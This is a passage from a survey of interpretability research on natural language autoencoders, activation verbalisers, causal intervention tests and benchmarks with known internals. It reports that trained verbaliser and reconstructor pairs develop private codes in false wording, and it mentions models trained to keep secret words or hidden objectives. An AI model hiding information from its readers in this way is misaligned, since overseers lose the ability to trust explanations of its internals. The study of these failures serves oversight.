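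False details can also remain in explanations because they have little effect on the reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction held up when the explanations were paraphrased and collapsed when Dingeto masked their content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the gist.

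Some true information earns no reward. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that rules out east and west is informative, but the lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. North and south average to zero, as do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the explanation.

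### Hidden codes and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting explanations without changing their meaning. For example, if the verbaliser had learned to pass on information through the order of its points, shuffling them would make the reconstruction worse. Shuffling, paraphrasing and translating into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but that removes real content.

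These tests would miss a code that lies in the meanings of words, because a French translation would preserve the swap of "Russian" and "Korean". A better test is to give the explanations to a separately trained reconstructor. Dingeto did this with synthetic texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. The original reconstructors relied on the coded parts in 53% to 89% of cases, compared with 8% to 23% for the separately trained ones. In a similar test of two released NLAs, Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

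Plain falsehoods are a more common problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a substantial share of claims about the input text were false. This share stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. The two teams studied different models and judged claims differently, which may explain why they found different trends.

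An explanation can contain many errors and still be informative. One source text in the study by Lek and colleagues gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave three invented names instead, but correctly described the sentence as being about someone's real name. A judge model given only the released NLAs' explanations picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

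This fits the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to read explanations for themes and distrust details. They also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens. Both rules are based on claims about the input, which researchers can check against the text. Nobody has shown that they hold equally well for claims about what the model is thinking, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Recurring claims may also be less independent than they look, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and could lead to the same mistake.

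Knowing the themes of a conversation isn't enough to answer a question that depends on a detail. Denamganaï asked a language model to pick out the true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives with one or two claims changed. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the model scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen, about 25% with those for Gemma, and 92% to 100% with the transcript.

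### Steering with an edited explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and test what the edit does to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, before the model had written anything, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the next line with that word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and computed the difference

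Δ = *R*(edited) − *R*(original).

They then added it to the activation at the line break, with a strength α:

*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The edit made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

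The result shows that the direction affects the output, but adding anything related to "mouse" might make the word more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit added no number to the text. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model relied on. But the behaviour depended on small prompt details and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

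### Layers, positions and training time

Most NLAs read a single layer, and their output depends on which one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and applied them to versions of the model that keep a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the layer mattered in a model with a hidden objective. An NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the central idea behind the objective, but one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

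Results also depend on which part of a transcript the NLA explains. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers usually apply it to only part of a long transcript. In the tests by Bazzani and Mossing, the secret word appeared mostly in explanations of activations from the start of the model's reply, and averaging activations over a longer stretch to save money made the word harder to find. But averaging made it easier to detect that the model was inventing a fact, because signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage.

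More training doesn't always improve an NLA's explanations. Results on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved sharply over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model might have solved a maths problem. A high FVE is therefore a poor reason to prefer one NLA over another. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made the explanations more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

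### Reading or guessing

A verbaliser is a language model, so it could recover the gist of the input from an activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt, and LIT trains a model to answer questions much as an activation oracle does. On a common benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly both with LIT and when it saw only the text. Success on that benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

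Li and colleagues then trained a target model on facts about invented people. Verbalisers that had not seen these facts scored zero on all six attributes, such as favourite food. That result alone could mean that the facts were hard to read from the activations. The strongest evidence for guessing comes from the reverse experiment, in which the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful reading would have scored zero, but the verbalisers gave the invented facts 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had ten or fewer options, but those guesses also came from the verbaliser's own training.

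The strongest evidence for reading comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They collected English essays by native speakers of nine languages, blog posts by people of different ages and book excerpts from different periods, and removed any that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name the writer's native language, the writer's age or the book's period, using 32 wordings of the request. They gave it either the document or an NLA's explanations of activations from a few random positions in the document. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording. The NLA's verbaliser was a retrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so the model's ordinary ability to answer from the text can't explain the gain.

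This is good evidence that activations contain usable information that the model doesn't report when asked, but it doesn't show that the model had already drawn the conclusion. The verbaliser was warm-started on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned from them to infer such attributes from other clues in the activation. The text does contain such clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the attributes much better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone.

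Artificially added concepts avoid this difficulty because neither the text nor general knowledge could supply them. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model read unrelated documents. The NLA's explanations picked up such concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24.

Verbalisers do both, and a single explanation doesn't reveal which parts came from where. Anyone who already has the transcript also needs to know whether the explanations add anything to it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts. An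 AI agent had to predict whether edits like this one would change a model's behaviour. For both models tested, the agent predicted no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the transcript alone.

The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the explanations included an explicit causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The activations may still contain this information. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

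## Testing by intervention whether a representation is used

To test whether a model relies on what a probe, a dictionary or a verbal readout has found in an activation, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. These experiments are easy to run and repeat but harder to interpret. The output may stay the same even when researchers change something the model uses, and it may change a lot when they alter something the model doesn't use. Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same test.

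### Four interventions

Suppose a probe has found a direction *v*, of length 1, that separates Russian speakers from English speakers at some layer. An activation *h* contains the amount *v*·*h* of this direction. Ablation removes it:

*h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*.

If the Russian replies stop, the model probably needed something in that direction. But if ordinary prompts all have an amount near 5, setting it to zero creates a state that they never produce, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Researchers therefore often substitute the average amount, or the amount from a random prompt. They ablate whole attention heads or layers in the same ways.

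Activation patching uses two prompts, for example one from a Russian speaker (the clean prompt) and a similar one from an English speaker (the corrupted prompt).

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its clean value and let the later layers compute as usual.

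If *M* is a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of a Russian reply, the patch restores this share of the difference:

recovery = (*M*(patched) − *M*(corrupted)) / (*M*(clean) − *M*(corrupted)).

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the ratio can also fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when *M* differs little between the two prompts.

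Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction, *h* + α*v*, and needs no second prompt. It shows what a push along *v* does. If α is much larger than the amounts that occur naturally, the result says little about what the model does when nobody pushes. A variant rescales the amount that is already there:

*h* + (α − 1)(*v*·*h*)*v*.

Here α = 0 is ablation, α = 1 leaves the activation alone, and larger values amplify the direction.

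Interchange interventions test a more definite claim. Suppose someone believes that a network adds three numbers by first computing *S* = *x* + *y* and then adding *z*, and that certain activations hold *S*. She runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then repeats the first run with those activations taken from the second. If she is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. Patching would only measure how far the answer moved, whereas this experiment predicts where it should land. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that come true:

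IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tried).

In the notation of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − *L*(*e*), where every swap has equal weight and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. The paper criticizes researchers for usually reporting IIA as a single number without a margin of error, although it comes from a sample of input pairs and often from a search that involves chance.

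### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that part works normally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* turns both ideas into scores. If *S* is a set of components and *M* the average score for the behaviour,

necessity = 1 − *M*(*S* ablated) / *M*(intact model),

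sufficiency = *M*(everything except *S* ablated) / *M*(intact model).

Both formulas treat zero as the score of a model that lacks the behaviour, but not every *M* is zero for such a model. If *M* is accuracy on yes-or-no questions, a model that has lost the ability still gets half of them right by guessing. An ablation that completely removes the ability from a previously perfect model therefore gets a necessity score of only 0.5.

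The survey adds a score for specificity, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours. If ablating the "Russian" direction lowers both the rate of Russian replies and arithmetic accuracy by 0.6, specificity is 0.5, and the edit may have damaged the model in general. The survey also recommends ablating random components of the same size for comparison. It reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

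### Two pathways to one answer

*Dead Salmons* describes a tiny network in which ablation is misleading. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output *Y* is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output always equals *X*, and it is overdetermined because either pathway alone would be enough to produce it.

Ablating either *A* or *B* alone (setting it to 0) changes nothing, because the other still delivers the answer. Someone who ablates one node at a time will give both a necessity score of 0 and may conclude that the model uses neither. Researchers can make the same mistake with real language models, whose redundant pathways sometimes compensate for an ablation. This is called the hydra effect.

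The table compares the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside it, with two experiments, one that sets *A* to 1 and one that sets *B* to 1. Intervening on a node outside the circuit does not change the circuit's prediction, because that node is already ablated. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree, and *p* is the share of inputs with *X* = 1.

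| Circuit | Output with the rest ablated | Error | Prediction if *A* = 1 | Prediction if *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0 | *p* | 0 | 0 |
| {*A*} | *X* | 0 | 1 | *X* |
| {*B*} | *X* | 0 | *X* | 1 |
| {*A*, *B*} | *X* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | *X* | | 1 | 1 |

The ablation test gives {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} the same perfect score, and testing more inputs won't separate them. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between {*A*} and {*B*}, which are the same size. Swapping the names of the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the nodes alike must rank these two circuits equally. Worse, a preference for small circuits rules out {*A*, *B*}, the only one of the three that describes the whole network.

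Setting *A* to 1 makes the network output 1 for every input. The circuit {*B*} predicts an output of *X*, which is wrong when *X* = 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out {*A*} in the same way, leaving only {*A*, *B*}. Both are interchange interventions, because each node takes the value 1 when *X* = 1.

Setting a node to 0 would also distinguish the circuits if each circuit had to predict the result. When *A* is set to 0, the network still outputs *X* through *B*, but the circuit {*A*} predicts 0. The usual test is weak because it never requires a circuit to predict what happens when one of its own nodes changes.

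In this example, it is obvious which experiments to run, but in a large network, a second pathway may work only on certain prompts. *Dead Salmons* acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

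One way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The team found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the activations always matched the gates' correct outputs. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of more than 500 per circuit.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR:

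- Check whether at least one input is 1, check whether the inputs are not both 1, and require both.
- Check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

They found 159 perfect matches (an IIA of 1) between the steps of these algorithms and groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm. The two algorithms imply that the network keeps track of different information. The second has the same intermediate values for the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, so after that step it can no longer distinguish them, while the first still can.

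The raw counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A working circuit will often still work with a spare neuron added, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. The network, with six hidden neurons, is also far smaller than a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to XOR. And the two algorithms with perfect scores show that an explanation can pass every interchange test without being the only one that does.

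### Patching part of an activation

Researchers often patch only a direction or a small subspace, because one activation contains many things at once. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that such a patch can activate a pathway that the model wasn't using, which they called an interpretability illusion.

A layer with two coordinates is enough to show the mechanism. The first coordinate equals *X*, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every normal input, though later layers would respond if it weren't. The activation is therefore (0, 0) when *X* = 0 and (1, 0) when *X* = 1. Now consider the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. The activations contain amounts 0 and 0.71 of it. Patching this amount from the second run into the first gives

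(0, 0) + 0.71*v* = (0.5, 0.5).

The second coordinate is now 0.5, so the output changes. The model gets no information about *X* from this layer, even though the change in output makes *v* appear to carry that information. Patching the first coordinate alone has no effect because nothing downstream uses it. Patching the second alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Patching both gives (1, 0), which also has no effect.

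The last of these suggests a simple check: patch the whole layer too. If patching part of an activation changes the output more than patching all of it, the part may be having its effect through a state that the model never reaches by itself. The risk is greatest when researchers use an optimiser to find the direction. Distributed alignment search, for example, adjusts a subspace by gradient descent until interchange interventions on it give the predicted outputs, and a subspace can produce those outputs by activating a dormant pathway.

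In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover explanations that most researchers would want to keep. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply concerns how common the problem is and what to call it. It doesn't rule out the possibility in the two-coordinate example, so a successful subspace patch still needs the comparison with the whole layer.

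### Alignment maps that are too flexible

Every claim of causal abstraction depends on an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses linear subspaces for this map. But a network may represent a variable along a curve, such as days of the week on a circle, and a more flexible map could capture such a representation.

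Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the test can become meaningless if it allows any map between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables. Under mild assumptions, the network then counts as implementing the algorithm, whatever it computes. According to *Dead Salmons*, the proof covers networks with random weights.

In the addition example, suppose a random network gives every input a different activation. A sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the activation, adds *x* and *y*, and assigns the total to *S*. When someone swaps in a new value of *S*, the map translates it into an activation that happens to produce the required output, if one exists. The swap succeeds even though the map, not the network, has done the addition. The same thing happens when a powerful probe memorises random tags.

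Researchers can guard against this by keeping the map simple and by running the same search on a random network. But a linear map assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, so a low IIA may mean only that this assumption is wrong. A random network is also a weak control when the map is linear. A trained network that solves the task by another known method would provide a harder test.

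### Readable thoughts put to a causal test

Some experimental models reason without writing down their steps. After reading a problem, such a model feeds its last activation back in as the next input, repeating this a few times before answering. Researchers call these activations latent thoughts, and earlier papers had found readable patterns in them. In puzzles about following links through a graph, the latent thoughts first favoured several candidate nodes and then concentrated on those that lead to the target, much like a systematic search. In arithmetic problems, researchers used the logit lens to decode intermediate results from them, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

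*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Coconut and CODI, with controls, all trained from GPT-2 Small. One control had the same training schedule as Coconut but used learned "pause" tokens instead of feeding activations back into the model. This control also showed the search pattern, and its intermediate results could be decoded more often than CODI's. The patterns therefore don't depend on the feedback that was supposed to explain them.

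The team then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy as a percentage. The Coconut variant in the table went through its training stages in a partly mixed order.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

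Removing Coconut's thoughts makes no measurable difference on graph puzzles, even though the thoughts look like a search. On arithmetic, Coconut loses most of its accuracy without them.

Removal leaves open whether the model uses the thoughts when they are there, since another pathway might take over, as *B* does for *A*. Aswal and colleagues therefore also patched them. They ran the model on a problem with a different answer, inserted activations from the original problem, and measured how much of the original behaviour came back:

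effect = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted).

Each KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the original run. On graph puzzles, patching the thoughts restored almost nothing in any model, so the thoughts seem to have little influence there even when present. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together had a stronger effect than patching any other position in CODI and both versions of Coconut.

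The two tests give opposite results for the mixed version. Its arithmetic accuracy rises by about eight points without the thoughts, but when they are present they strongly influence the answer. The model therefore uses its thoughts even though they make it less accurate, which a necessity score alone would not show.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, and multiplied the thought's component along them by up to 100. On graph puzzles, high multiples changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-token model significantly more often than scaling random directions by the same amount did. The researchers conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that even thoughts that seem idle have some influence. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the model would not produce a thought with a component 100 times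 its normal size, and the researchers acknowledge that their interventions can push a model out of its normal range. The models were also small, and each was trained on only one task.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm, and that an explanation is correct only if it describes that algorithm. Their best argument is that explanations that agree on every tested case may differ on untested ones. The circuits {*A*} and {*B*} agree on every ordinary input, but if something unusual pushed *B* to 1, someone who believed in {*A*} would predict the wrong output. Safety researchers often care most about unusual inputs. Realists can also argue that when two explanations fit the results equally well, the experiments may only have been too weak, since two more interventions settled the two-pathway example.

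No one has a general method for finding the decisive experiment. The two XOR algorithms both had an IIA of 1, so even a perfect score didn't distinguish them. A realist could answer that the network runs both algorithms side by side, as the small example uses both pathways. That may be true, but IIA measures each algorithm separately, so it doesn't test whether the network runs both.

For pragmatists, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. If two explanations support the same predictions and edits, an engineer can use either equally well. Pluralist philosophers of science add that one phenomenon can have several good explanations because people ask different questions about it or need different levels of detail.

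Pluralism doesn't resolve the conflict that Méloux and colleagues found, because they held the question and the type of explanation fixed. Usefulness also needs a proper test because, as *Dead Salmons* points out, an explanation may do well on a practical benchmark even though it would do just as well on a random network. The paper's position is close to pragmatism, since it lets the researcher choose the question.

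A third group would break ties by simplicity and other qualities of good theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a real dispute in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Scientists in every field face rival theories that fit the data, they argue, and choose by "explanatory virtues", properties that make a theory more likely to be true. One is being hard to vary. An explanation *E* has this virtue if no small change to it would raise

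log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* measures complexity. An explanation that can absorb any awkward result through a small amendment fails this test. Another virtue is fruitfulness, which is success with data that nobody had when devising the explanation.

These criteria can be useful in practice. In an example that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, researchers chose SAEs by the number of bits needed to describe the activations instead of by the number of active features. This avoided unwanted splitting of features, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation unique. The example also shows that results depend on how simplicity is measured. One can count the entities in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures may favour different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that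 the right measure for interpretability is an open question.

Some researchers see promise in compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should give a tight guarantee with a short proof, so researchers can compare explanations on both counts. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

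Even an agreed measure of simplicity would leave some ties. *Dead Salmons* notes that many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for both accuracy and minimal size. {*A*} and {*B*} also tie under any measure that treats the nodes alike. Fruitfulness would count against both once someone set the other node to 1, but then a new experiment would have settled the question.

Whether a developer needs to rule out other explanations depends on what she claims. If she claims only that an edit stops the model's unwanted Russian replies, she needs evidence about the edit and its side effects, but doesn't need to show which mechanism is responsible. If she claims that the model replies in Russian because it takes the user to be a Russian speaker, she has to rule out other explanations for those replies.

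### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva avoid choosing among explanations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, they ask whether two networks share an explanation, whatever it is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they approximate the idea with a procedure:

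1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour. The variants should have the same explanation as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear function can translate the activations of one network into those of another.
3. In each of *n* rounds, check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of the first as to the second network. Do the same with the roles reversed.
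4. Count the number *s* of times, out of 2*n*, that the answer is yes, and compute congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the networks work differently, a variant will always be closer to its own family, so *s* = 2*n* and congruity is 0. If they share an explanation, the family should make no difference. A variant will then be closer to its own family about half the time, so *s* = *n* and congruity is 1.

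Sun and Toneva first tried this where they knew the right answer. They wrote six transformers by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count, and they made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorters and counters, so it also reflected how similar the methods were.

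They then turned to indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. The method matched Pythia-160M with Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 15 times as large. If such results hold up, others could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same explanation. Two of the smaller Pythia models also had raised congruity with GPT-2 models, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

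The method only partly avoids the problem of rival circuits. To make variants, one must know which components don't matter, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits. In the two-pathway network, someone who had settled on {*A*} would treat *B* as irrelevant and might set it to 1, producing a "variant" that no longer computes *X*.

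## Checking methods on models whose internals are known

Several explanations can fit the results of interventions equally well, so it helps to know how often a method finds the right one. Researchers measure this by testing the method on models they have built to work in a particular way. They know different things for certain about each model, and usually not everything about how it works.

| Test case | Known for certain | Not known |
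|---|---|---|
| Program compiled into weights | Every variable, where it is stored and which part computes it | Whether training would ever produce such a network |
| Program trained into a network | Which parts affect the output on the tested inputs | How each part stores its variable, and what happens on other inputs |
| Synthetic activations | The direction of every feature and when it is active | Whether a real model's features are like these |
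| Text with labelled concepts | What each sentence contains | Whether and how the model represents it |
| Planted objective | The training data and the behaviour in tests | How the model represents the objective, or whether it has one |
| Injected concept | The added vector, and where and when it enters | What the vector means to the model |

### Programs written into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes a feed-forward layer, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of all other variables.

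One example program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". The model compiled from it has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running share. Because this layout is known, any method whose findings contradict it can be identified as wrong.

The weights of compiled models don't come from training. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in these models are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. A method could do well on them by exploiting the zeros, or badly because it was designed for ordinary networks.

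Gupta and colleagues therefore train more ordinary-looking transformers to follow a known program. During training, they make the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. A network can pass this test even if nodes that shouldn't matter affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2 and the network adds up three nodes, which compute 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. The network's output matches the program's, even when the first node's value is swapped, but changing either of the other two nodes alone changes the output. So they also swap the values of nodes that shouldn't matter, and penalise any effect. They trained their main 16 models until the models passed both tests on all the validation data.

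The full collection has 86 models, including one with a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The models' structure is known only down to whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and a part that is idle on the training task may be active on other inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* takes a similar approach, converting compiled programs into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones.

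Researchers can use models with known circuits to determine which method is better when other comparisons are inconclusive. Earlier comparisons had left it unclear whether ACDC, which prunes connections that make little difference to the output, was better than a method that learns which nodes to keep. On the 16 main models, ACDC was clearly better (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it, did poorly, but a refined version performed about as well as ACDC.

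### Synthetic activations

To test SAEs, researchers don't need a language model at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated 16,384 random directions *d* in 768 dimensions and built each artificial activation as

*h* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

On average, 34 of the amounts *c* are above zero. Many features can be active only when a "parent" feature is, to imitate the way "golden retriever" implies "dog" in language. Features with the same parent are mutually exclusive, and some unrelated features tend to occur together.

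Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct with the share of the true feature's activations that it detects. A perfect score is 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while probes trained with labels reached 0.974. The matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. When the same features had to fit into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its match with the true features got worse.

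Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are directions, which is true in this test, so a design that fails it is very unlikely to work on a real model. Their SAEs had only 4,096 entries for 16,384 features and were bound to merge or omit some, but they argue that SAEs for real models are also too small.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this objection by giving SAEs the correct number of features, 3,200, and the correct sparsity, 20. Three designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of two versions of the data, so recovery was possible in that version. But the 3,200 features are crowded into only 100 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.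 If features in real activations are less crowded than this, the failure is less worrying.

Artificial features have no meaning, so researchers can't use them to test the descriptions they attach to SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether common benchmark scores track true quality, but it can check only three of them. One is sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict a label.

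### Known concepts in ordinary text

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used real language models and controlled the text rather than the models. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science) of each one. They could also make two concepts occur together more often, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. They then tested how well probes and sparse autoencoders recovered the concepts from the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

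Each method's score was the average, across concepts, of the correlation between a concept and the feature whose activation tracked it best. Probes scored higher than SAEs, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached 0.9. The probes' scores began to fall once that correlation passed 0.5. An SAE variant called an SSAE, which trains on differences between pairs of activations, was the best or close to the best of the methods that don't use labels. Most SAE features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. When a probe could use only a limited number of features, its accuracy generally kept improving until it had about ten.

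If most features track one concept, one might expect that steering a feature would change only that concept. Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum activation, and used a probe on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. They define

selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in unrelated concepts|.

A value of 1 means that the target changed as much as all the unrelated concepts together. A second score, independence, divides the effect of a concept's own feature by the combined effects of the features for unrelated concepts. These are the averages when the two chosen concepts were only weakly correlated (0.1) in the training data:

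| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

All the averages are below 1, so steering a feature typically affected the unrelated concepts combined more than its target. The features were still partly selective. The sum covers about eight concept values, such as past tense and passive voice, so a feature that changed every concept value equally would score only about 0.12.

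Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features. The joint effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an *R*² of at least 0.98. The side effects therefore come from the individual features, not from interactions between them. Showing that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that each controls only its own concept.

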